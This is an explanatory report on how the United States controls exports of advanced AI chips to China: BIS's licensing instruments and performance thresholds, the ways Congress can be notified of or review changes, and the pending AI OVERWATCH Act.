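# Congressional notification before changes to US export controls on advanced computing

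## How the United States controls exports of advanced chips

The United States restricts exports of the advanced computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship these chips to China and a number of other countries. BIS writes the rules and decides licence applications, and it can tighten or loosen the controls within days. Congress gave the executive branch this power in a 2018 law, which also requires it to tell certain committees about some decisions in advance. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would also require Commerce to notify Congress and then wait before licensing certain chips for China. There is disagreement about whether such requirements change what Commerce does.

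### Who holds the power

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and presidents control exports because Congress has delegated that power to them by statute. Congress has passed four comprehensive laws since 1949 delegating control over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026). The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), is in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. It directs the president to control exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Secretary of Commerce does most of this work on the president's behalf, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The rules issued by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make up the Export Administration Regulations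 (EAR), which determine which goods need a licence, for which destinations and for which users.

The committees of jurisdiction for BIS, those formally responsible for it, are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The State Department handles arms sales under a separate law, and the committees for those are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations. The Senate committee that oversees chip export controls therefore lacks Senate Foreign Relations' decades of practice in reviewing arms sales.

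BIS also works with fewer procedural checks than most agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and delay the rule's start. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from those steps and from the APA's provisions for judicial review (U.S. Code). A new chip rule that BIS announced in January 2026 took effect the day it was published (BIS, 2026). A company or member of Congress who objects to such a rule may have no formal chance to say so beforehand, so notice to the committees matters more than it would in ordinary regulation.

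### Four ways to change what may be sold

BIS can change policy in more than one way, each of which can alter, for example, where Nvidia may sell its H200, a chip for data centres.

The most visible way to change these controls is a published rule. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS changed its licence review policy, the stated starting point for deciding applications, for sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing of the chips in the United States. The law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that the change applied only to exports from the United States. An application to send an H200 from a warehouse in Singapore to China still faced a presumption of denial.

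Exporters still needed a licence under that rule before they could ship any chips. BIS decides each application separately, and the U.S. Code allows it to attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. BIS could refuse every application for the H200 under case-by-case review, or approve a few under a presumption of denial, without changing the EAR.

BIS can also decide not to enforce a rule it has published. In January 2025 it issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement for chips of the H200's class to the whole world. Under that rule, Nvidia would have needed a licence or an exception to sell H200s to a customer in Poland, a US ally to which the earlier chip rules had not applied. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement meant that Nvidia could again make the sale without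 a licence or exception, before any formal repeal.

An "is informed" letter adds a licence requirement without a published rule. Congress authorised Commerce to tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. If BIS suspected the Polish customer of passing H200s to China, it could write to Nvidia, which would then need a licence to supply that customer. A competitor that had not received a letter could keep selling its own chips to the same customer. In April 2025, BIS used a letter to stop sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China. The public usually learns of such a letter only if the company discloses it.

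The choice among these instruments affects Congress because ECRA's general duty of advance notice applies to amendments of the EAR. A letter or a decision on one licence does not amend the EAR, so the duty does not cover it.

### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence at all depends largely on arithmetic. The EAR contain a list of controlled goods, and the entry for advanced chips is number 3A090. BIS printed the entry in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It rests on two quantities. One is total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power:

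TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI systems consist mostly of such steps. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Halving it often doubles the speed, but the formula is designed so that this does not change the TPP. For example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest one counts.

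Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the main version of the H200. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The control list counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half the advertised figure, or 1,979 trillion. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The other quantity is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits made with newer, "non-planar" transistors. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or roughly 19.4. The rules use density as well as TPP because a buyer could otherwise collect many small, efficient chips, each just under the TPP limit, and end up with the same computing power.

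The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H200 exceeds each of these thresholds by a factor of about three or more. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Neither tier covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, if their TPP is below 4,800.

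Such exact thresholds encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a speed of 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, on a processor the same size as the H200's. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, so it falls short of one of the lower tier's two tests by 32 points of TPP and the other by a small margin of density. BIS therefore needed a letter to stop its sale. The H200 is well above the threshold for requiring a licence, so its export depends on how BIS treats applications. The January 2026 rule set a separate threshold for that review. According to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, only chips with a TPP below 21,000 are eligible for case-by-case review, and the H200 is under that limit with some room to spare.

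### Chip controls since 2022

The order of events, for orientation:

- October 2022: BIS issued its first controls on advanced computing chips on the 7th, as it recounted a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds in 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with effect from 17 November.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which also introduced controls on the trained parameters of some advanced AI models.
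- April to July 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China and then reversed itself. In May it dropped enforcement of the diffusion rule.
- December 2025: President Trump announced on the 8th that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the US government.
- January 2026: BIS published the rule on the H200 on the 15th. On the 21st the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.
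- April 2026: BIS moved a deadline for chip designers to 31 December 2026, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), and left the performance thresholds as they were.

### Degrees of congressional involvement

When Congress delegates a power, it can stay involved in how that power is used to varying degrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes the available oversight mechanisms in order of complexity. The table arranges them by how much they constrain the executive.

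| Form | What the executive must do | If Congress does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | Account for what it has done | The action stands | Commerce's annual report on export controls, due by 31 December |
| Advance notice | Tell Congress before acting | The action goes ahead, with no set wait | Amendments to the EAR |
| Notice-and-wait requirement | Tell Congress, then hold off for a fixed number of days | The action goes ahead when the days run out | Certain licences for countries that support terrorism, 30 days |
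| Joint resolution of disapproval | Usually the same, while Congress considers a measure to block the action | The action goes ahead | Major arms sales |
| Joint resolution of approval | Wait until Congress passes a law permitting the action | The action does not happen | The proposed REINS Act, for major rules of federal agencies |

The column on inaction matters most in practice because Congress takes no action on the great majority of executive decisions. In every row but the last, inaction favours the executive.

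How much time Congress has to respond also depends on how a statute defines the review period, the fixed number of days between notice and the earliest lawful action. Thirty calendar days beginning in late July may include almost no days on which Congress sits, whereas thirty days of session can take months. Congress can also let an action take partial effect during the review. Since even a long review period may be too short to pass ordinary legislation, Congress sometimes adds a fast-track procedure. This typically lets members bring a resolution to the floor if the committee has not acted by a deadline, and limits debate so that a Senate minority cannot filibuster the resolution.

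### *INS v. Chadha* and the two-thirds problem

Until 1983 Congress had a stronger tool than most of these, the "legislative veto". A statute would delegate a power to the executive but let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel a particular use of it by a vote that did not go to the president. Congress had written such clauses into hundreds of statutes.

The Supreme Court ended the legal force of legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under power that Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. The statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule a suspension. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution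 that members had not seen in print. Chadha then challenged the order to deport him.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, began with the effect of the House's vote, which forced Chadha to leave when he would otherwise have stayed. The vote therefore altered "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress, and an act that does that is legislation, whatever Congress calls it. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president to be signed or vetoed. Once Congress has delegated a decision, it must accept the result until it changes the law through that process. Two weeks later the Court upheld a ruling against a two-chamber veto because it also bypassed the president.

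Justice White argued in dissent that this left Congress a bad choice between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its lawmaking function to the executive. Export control is a fair example. Congress can hardly legislate on each new chip, and the more discretion it gives BIS, the less it can do about any one decision.

The Court left notice-and-wait requirements in place and explained why in a footnote. A waiting period gives Congress time to review an action and pass a law against it, but it does not let either chamber stop the action by itself. The Court had approved such a requirement in 1941 for the rules of procedure in federal courts. It noted that Congress used the waiting period in 1973 to pass a law delaying the proposed Rules of Evidence, which Congress later revised.

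The law is less settled when Congress can extend the waiting period. One statute sets a period of 30 days but extends it automatically if Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, to give the president time to consider a veto and then Congress time to attempt an override. The Congressional Research Service finds arguments on both sides of whether such an extension is constitutional. It changes what the executive may lawfully do, but it is short and supports the procedure that *Chadha* requires. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

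Under *Chadha*, a joint resolution of disapproval must go to the president, who can be expected to veto it because the action it would block is normally one the president wants. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With every seat filled and every member voting, that means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so the president can sustain the veto with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. A fast-track procedure can bring a resolution to a vote, but it does not reduce the number of votes needed for an override.

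The Congressional Research Service lists four exceptions: a new president who dislikes a predecessor's rule, actions by bodies outside the president's control, a president who prefers to give way, and enough opposition in Congress to override a veto. The first two are of little use for chips, because a new president can have BIS rewrite the rule without Congress, and BIS answers to the president through the Secretary of Commerce. Congress would therefore have to persuade the president or gather enough votes to override a veto.

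A joint resolution of approval shifts the burden to the executive, which has to win a majority in both chambers. Either chamber can stop the action by declining to vote, and the president has no reason to veto permission for something the administration proposed. However, Congress must spend time on every proposal, including those that nobody opposes. A 1948 immigration law required both chambers to approve each suspended deportation, and within a year the House Judiciary Committee had concluded that the system was unworkable with thousands of cases annually. Chip licences could raise the same difficulty if applications were numerous. Some lawyers also argue that requiring approval for the use of a power the executive already holds is effectively a one-chamber veto. Defenders of the requirement reply that both chambers and the president still have to act before anything becomes law. No court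 has decided the question.

Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes after *Chadha*, by one count nearly 1,000 between the decision and the end of 2013. Courts would not enforce them, but agencies sometimes comply, and an agency has reason to respect the wishes of the committee that funds it each year. Arms sales have a similar custom called the informal hold. A committee leader asks the State Department to delay formal notice of a sale, and the department generally does so, although no statute requires it to.

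## What current law requires Commerce to tell Congress

Commerce must notify two committees before it amends its export rules, but the law does not say how far in advance. ECRA imposes a waiting period on licences only for countries designated as supporters of terrorism, which do not include China. Congress has stronger rights to information after Commerce makes a decision, because certain committee leaders can request licence files. The Congressional Review Act separately requires agencies to submit finished rules to Congress.

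| Duty | When Congress learns of the decision | Does it cover chips for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of amendments to the EAR (section 4821) | Beforehand, with no set period | Changes to the rules, but not single licences |
| Notice of licences for state sponsors of terrorism (section 4813) | At least 30 days beforehand | No |
| Committee access to licensing information (section 4820) | On request, with no deadline for the reply | Yes |
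| Yearly list of licence applications (section 4815) | Afterwards | Only if the buyer is on one of two BIS lists |
| Annual report (section 4824) | By 31 December, for the previous fiscal year | In summary |
| Submission under the Congressional Review Act | Before a rule takes effect, with 60 days' delay for some major rules | Published rules |

### Notice of changes to the rules

Under ECRA's general notice requirement, section 4821 of the U.S. Code, the president "shall notify in advance" the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees of any proposed amendments to the EAR, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale of such amendments". The duty applies whether BIS is tightening or loosening the rules, and it covers small changes. The Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies subject to special licence requirements, is in a supplement to the EAR, so adding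 or removing one company is an amendment.

The sentence omits most of what a committee would need to object in time. It sets no minimum notice period, so BIS could email the committees an hour before releasing a rule and still have notified them in advance. BIS must explain the amendment, but it does not have to supply the text, brief members or answer their questions. If BIS tells the committees nothing, section 4821 does not delay or void the amendment.

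It is also unclear which step the notice must come before. BIS filed a rule on advanced chips for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipments of such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Depending on how strictly "in advance" is read, Commerce either had to notify the committees before the filing or had until the 19th. Either way, it could have complied with less than a week's notice.

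### The one waiting period for licences

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code is much more demanding, but it applies to few countries. It covers exports to a country when the Secretary of State has found that its government has repeatedly supported international terrorism and that the goods could contribute significantly to the country's military potential or help it support terrorism. For these exports, Commerce and State must notify House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking and Senate Foreign Relations at least 30 days before Commerce issues a licence.

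In the notice, the State Department must describe the goods and their capabilities, why the buyer wants them and how it intends to use them. The department must also explain why the sale is in the US national interest and assess how the sale would affect the buyer's military, the balance of forces in the region and US relations with neighbouring countries.

In late 2018 the list of state sponsors of terrorism consisted of Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2018). The list has changed since then, but China has never been on it. Commerce could therefore license 100,000 H200 chips for China without telling any committee beforehand, while it might have to send three committees a military analysis and wait 30 days before licensing one rack of servers for Iran.

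Even for Iran, ECRA gives Congress no special procedure for blocking the licence during the 30 days. Members could study the analysis, ask questions and make their objections public, but Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop the licence.

Section 4813 also restricts the removal of a country from the list. A determination "may not be rescinded unless" the president first sends Congress a report. If the country has had a fundamental change of leadership and policy, the president can send the report at any time before the removal takes effect. Otherwise, the president must send it at least 45 days before the removal takes effect and certify that the government has not supported terrorism in the previous six months. Both reports must also record the government's assurances about its future conduct.

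The word "unless" makes the report a condition of the power, so a president who skipped it would not have the authority to remove the country. Congress did the same in a 2024 law on technology for Iran, the No Technology for Terror Act. The Commerce Secretary may waive that law's requirements only after finding that a waiver is in the national interest and submitting a report to four committees. Section 4821 creates a duty to notify, but it has no wording that makes BIS's power to amend the EAR depend on the notice.

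### Access to licence files

Congress has a stronger position when it asks about decisions Commerce has already made. Section 4820 requires Commerce to withhold licence applications from the public, because they contain commercial secrets such as customers and prices, unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Under the same section, Commerce cannot use this confidentiality to justify withholding anything from Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

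The background to this provision is a 1975 dispute between Commerce and a House subcommittee under John Moss. The subcommittee had subpoenaed reports that companies had filed with Commerce about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to hand them over, and the subcommittee voted to begin contempt proceedings. In a Commerce Department letter (1975), Morton told Moss that he was relying on the confidentiality clause of the export control law then in force, not on executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep some communications secret. The Attorney General and the subcommittee's own witnesses disagreed about how far the clause reached. Morton gave the subcommittee the reports the following month.

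Congress ruled out Morton's argument in 1981 with an amendment that gave committees of appropriate jurisdiction a right to all information obtained under the export control laws. Either the chair or the ranking minority member (the committee's senior member from the smaller party) can request it. ECRA kept this arrangement almost unchanged.

Section 4820 lets the ranking minority member alone require Commerce to produce a licence file. This is unusual because committees normally issue subpoenas through the chair or by majority vote, so the minority cannot compel an agency to produce documents. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of Senate Banking, invoked a statutory power of this kind to demand information on the enforcement of chip controls, according to the committee minority's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

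This right has three practical weaknesses. Commerce has no deadline for replying. The text covers information "obtained" under the export control laws, which clearly includes a company's application but may not include an internal memo on whether to approve it. And a committee member who receives confidential information cannot disclose it unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest", so the minority would need votes from the majority. A ranking member could learn that Commerce had approved a large sale of H200s to a particular Chinese company and be unable to name the company in public.

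### Reports after the fact

Commerce must also report to Congress every year without being asked. Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires the report by 31 December, covering the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. It must address nine subjects, including the effect of the controls on national security and on US technological leadership, how long licences take, what other countries control, and "a summary of regulatory changes". The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

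The annual report's timetable makes it a poor way to warn Congress. The H200 rule took effect in January 2026, during fiscal 2026, so the report covering it is due on 31 December 2026, more than eleven months later. The required contents are also general. Commerce must summarise approved licences for "proscribed persons" but need not list each sale of advanced chips. BIS also has some freedom in what it emphasises. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 begins with a list of achievements, starting with about $324 million in penalties imposed during the calendar year.

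Congress required more detail in the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025. Commerce must report each year to the two committees of jurisdiction on certain licence applications. For each one, it must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the application date and the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of any end-use checks, in which officials verify that a buyer is using the goods as promised. The first report was due within a year of enactment.

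The report covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on either BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. If a Chinese internet company on neither list bought H200s, the sale would not appear. The duty to report is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so BIS could say it lacked the money to do the work. Only the aggregate statistics may be made public.

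The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) that committee leaders could already request all of this information. With the annual reports, they no longer have to know what to ask for. A committee that receives a list of every application for these buyers could find a pattern of approvals that it had no reason to suspect. Akin Gump expected that the reports might lead to hearings, new legislation or demands that BIS revoke particular licences, all of which would come after BIS had made its decision.

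ECRA also contains a few smaller reporting duties. One required a single report, within 180 days of the law's enactment in 2018, on how departments resolve disagreements over licences. Under another, if Commerce sets up a business worth more than $50,000 for an undercover investigation, it must tell the head of the GAO before selling it, as far in advance as Commerce considers practicable.

### How the 1979 law compares

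Before ECRA, the main law on these exports was the Export Administration Act of 1979. As later amended, it contained a forerunner of section 4821 that required the Secretary of Commerce to report to the same two committees on the "intent and rationale" of any proposed amendment to the regulations. In the report, the Secretary also had to weigh the cost to exporters against the benefit to licensing. ECRA dropped the requirement for that analysis and added the words "in advance".

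The older law set stricter requirements for some controls. The president could impose or expand controls for foreign policy reasons only after consulting Congress and submitting a report on their purpose and likely effects. These controls normally expired after a year unless the president extended them. Certain controls on farm exports ended after 60 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. This approval requirement, the most demanding form of congressional involvement, was part of ordinary export law for years.

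However, those duties applied when the president restricted trade, and did not require him to consult Congress before lifting a control. Congress wrote them largely to protect exporters, after controls such as the 1980 grain embargo on the Soviet Union had hurt American farmers. The recent dispute over H200s is about a decision to permit sales, so even the stricter parts of the 1979 law would be a poor model for giving Congress a say.

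The 1979 law also gave the public a larger formal role. Like ECRA, it exempted export controls from most of the APA, but its section on *Administrative procedure and judicial review* stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the government publish new controls as proposals and allow "meaningful opportunity for public comment". ECRA's section 4821 has no equivalent statement.

Unlike earlier laws, ECRA also has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Expiry dates in principle forced the executive to bargain with Congress for renewal, but in practice they gave Congress little leverage. When the 1979 law lapsed in 2001, President Bush kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, and his successors did the same until 2018.

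### Conditions on BIS's budget

Congress can also attach duties to an agency's annual funding. It funded BIS for fiscal 2026 through a spending act whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The signing came eight days after BIS published the H200 rule.

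The act gives BIS $235 million. The paragraph on BIS sets two conditions, one about its activities abroad and one about payments it collects for services. Neither requires BIS to notify or brief anyone about licences or rules. The same act requires two other parts of Commerce, the Patent and Trademark Office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to each send the appropriations committees a spending plan for certain funds, and they may spend those funds only under a set procedure. Congress could write a similar condition for BIS, for example by withholding part of its budget until it briefs the committees on chip licences.

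The structure of BIS's budget limits this leverage more than its size does. Of the $235 million, $94 million (40 percent) remains available until BIS spends it, and the rest expires at the end of the fiscal year. A threat to withhold next year's money is weaker if the agency still has some of this year's.

Appropriators also give agencies instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. These instructions lack the bill's legal force, but agencies usually follow them. In July 2025 Senate appropriators called on Commerce to report on a possible programme to reward and protect people who expose illegal exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). A committee could use the same method to ask for a briefing before each major chip rule. This would be easier than amending ECRA, but BIS would not be legally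 required to wait for the committee's reaction.

Congress could also legislate through an annual defence bill, as it did with ECRA in 2018. But in December 2025 negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence act for 2026. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies, including Commerce, to send both chambers and the GAO a copy of each rule, a short description and the proposed effective date before the rule can take effect. Clerks log each submission in the *Congressional Record* (2026), where an export rule may appear in a long list with items such as revisions to Oregon's air-quality plan. Unlike notice under section 4821, this submission is the finished rule, so it comes too late to influence the drafting.

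ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Congressional Review Act. Section 4821 lists the parts of the APA that do not apply to export controls, and the Congressional Review Act is not on the list. A technical counterargument is that the Congressional Review Act takes its definition of a "rule" from a section of the APA that is on the list. But Congress could easily have named the Congressional Review Act if it had wanted to exclude it, and the two are still separate laws even though they share a definition.

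A "major" rule also cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the agency publishes it, whichever is later. A rule is major if the White House's regulatory office expects it to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or to have certain other large effects, such as a major increase in prices. Many chip rules could plausibly meet that test, since a single large order for data-centre chips can exceed $100 million.

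The president can waive the 60-day delay by executive order if a rule is necessary for national security. The agency can also set an earlier effective date if it finds "good cause" to skip public notice and comment, for instance because advance publicity would defeat the rule's purpose. BIS can argue that companies would rush to ship chips during the delay, which is a reasonable argument for a rule that tightens controls but a weak one for a rule that loosens them.

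The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. With the full delay, it could not have taken effect before 18 January 2027, so the government must either have decided that it was not a major rule or have relied on an exception.

Congress can use a fast-track procedure to overturn a rule it has received. If a Senate committee does not act on a joint resolution of disapproval within 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. The Senate may then debate it for up to ten hours and can pass it by a simple majority. The House has no equivalent procedure, so its leaders can prevent a vote. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no further effect and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" without new legislation.

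A resolution against a rule like that of January 2026 would restore the presumption of denial for H200s and prevent BIS from simply reissuing case-by-case review. But the president would have to sign the resolution, or Congress would have to override a veto. Congress overturned 20 rules under this law between 1996 and 2021, none of them from BIS.

If Congress receives a rule near the end of one session, it gets a new period in the next session to use the fast-track procedure against that rule. Members who take office in January 2027 should therefore be able to challenge the November 2026 rule, if BIS has submitted it.

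The Congressional Review Act does not cover every BIS decision. It excludes rules "of particular applicability", meaning those aimed at named parties, so it would not cover an "is informed" letter to Nvidia. Whether it covers general policy statements is less clear. In 2018 Congress used the law to overturn a bulletin on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had never issued as a formal regulation. On that precedent, BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule might count as a rule. But an agency that does not consider a statement a rule is unlikely to submit it to Congress, and members may then need a GAO opinion before they can use the fast-track procedure.

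### Could anyone sue over a missed notice?

If BIS loosened the rules on H200s without telling either committee, it would violate section 4821, but it would be hard to find someone who could sue.

Companies usually challenge regulations under the APA, but ECRA bars such challenges to most export control decisions. The 1979 law had a similar exemption, and a National Academies analysis of that law found that exporters could obtain review of a penalty more easily than review of an administrative decision. This remains true under ECRA, since a company facing a civil penalty has a right to a formal hearing. Companies can also bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers, but courts rarely accept the second argument.

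In this example, Nvidia would also have no reason to object to looser rules, because it would benefit from them. A person who thought the sales endangered national security would have difficulty suing, because federal courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a particular injury, and the danger would be one shared by the whole country.

A member of Congress could claim to have lost the chance to respond, but the main obstacle to such a lawsuit is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Six members had sued over the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual items of spending after signing them into law. They argued that it reduced the value of their votes. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because they described a loss of political power that all members shared. The Court also gave some weight to the fact that neither chamber had authorised the lawsuit.

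The Court did not rule out cases in which an official completely nullifies legislators' votes. In a 1939 case, a group of Kansas state senators had enough votes to defeat a measure, but officials treated it as passed. A missed notice about a chip rule is less drastic, because Congress could still hold a hearing or pass a law once it learned of the rule, though it would have lost time.

A committee leader might have a better case if Commerce refused to provide a licence file. A 1928 law gives any seven members of the House Oversight Committee a right to request information from agencies. Members used it to seek records about the government's lease of a building to Donald Trump's company for a hotel. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed them to sue, reasoning that the law gave them a right to the information and that the agency's refusal had injured them directly.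 Section 4820 similarly gives identifiable people a right to request information. But the ruling is no longer binding precedent. The Supreme Court agreed to review it, the members then dropped their lawsuit, and the Court vacated the decision in 2023.

A whole chamber of Congress is better placed to sue than its individual members because it can authorise a lawsuit about an injury to itself, but it would still need a majority willing to sue, a legal basis for the claim and a useful remedy. Courts have been reluctant to judge the adequacy of reports that Congress requires for its own use. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), an appeals court declined to judge whether the Interior Secretary had adequately reported to Congress on offshore oil leasing, and left that judgement to Congress. A court that took the same view of section 4821 might not intervene even if Commerce explained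 a rule in only one line.

The Congressional Review Act is not much easier to enforce, because it bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts have read this to prevent lawsuits over an agency's failure to submit a rule, although a few have disagreed.

### What Congress can do without a court

Congress's most forceful political response is to limit how an agency may spend money. It has done this in export control before: for years, its annual spending acts have barred agencies from using funds to require licences for small shipments of certain gun parts to Canada. Congress could likewise bar BIS from spending money to process H200 licences for China unless BIS had notified the committees 30 days earlier. The president could veto a bill with this condition but would also lose the funding in it, which makes a veto less attractive than one against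 a resolution that deals only with chips.

Committees can also use hearings and subpoenas. The 1975 dispute suggests that these can work even when the executive has a legal argument for refusing, since Morton handed over the reports before the full House voted on contempt. But Moss had the support of his subcommittee's majority. When the president's party controls a committee, the chair may prefer to settle a disagreement in private, and the minority can do little more than request files and publicise any refusal.

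A single senator can apply pressure by placing a hold on a nominee. The Senate confirms the under secretary who leads BIS and the two assistant secretaries below that post. It usually approves such nominees quickly by unanimous consent, and a hold warns that one senator will refuse that consent. The majority can still confirm the nominee, but it has to use scarce floor time. A senator might offer to lift a hold in return for a briefing on chip licences. Holds became somewhat less effective in September 2025, when the Republican majority changed Senate procedure to allow large groups of lower-ranking nominees to be confirmed with a single vote.

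## What the AI OVERWATCH Act would add

Commerce can currently license any number of advanced chips for China without telling Congress beforehand. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to send two committees a copy of each proposed licence, certify that the sale would not cause certain kinds of harm, and wait at least 30 days before approving it. Versions written since April 2026 would also ban sales of the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200. The versions differ on whether Congress would get its own procedure for blocking a licence.

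The Act is not yet law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that includes a version of it. The House had not yet voted on that text.

### From a House bill to the defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the original bill, H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on 18 December 2025 with six Republican co-sponsors. Ten days earlier, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025), Mast compared the bill to the oversight Congress already has of arms sales.

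The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after BIS published its rule on the H200. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would write "important national security requirements" from that rule into law. The rule's TPP figure of 21,000 became central to later versions of the bill.

On 30 April Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 4456, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Three of its six sponsors were Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. In late June Mast proposed adding almost the same text to the House's annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Rules Committee decides whether members may vote on such a proposal. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House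 narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

Banks announced on 14 July that the Act was also in the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). A press report that his office reposted the next day (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026) more cautiously described the Act as part of a package of changes from the senators managing the bill, whose fate was still uncertain. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The report also said the new version cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

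The table compares the original bill with the two that followed it in the spring and summer.

| | H.R. 6875 as introduced (December 2025) | S. 4456 (April 2026) | Mast amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | Same rules as other advanced chips | Commerce must refuse every licence | Commerce must refuse every licence |
| Wait before each licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
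| Resolution to block a licence | Yes, with a fast-track procedure | No | Yes, without a fast-track procedure |
| Existing licences | End when the bill becomes law | End when the bill becomes law | End when the bill becomes law |
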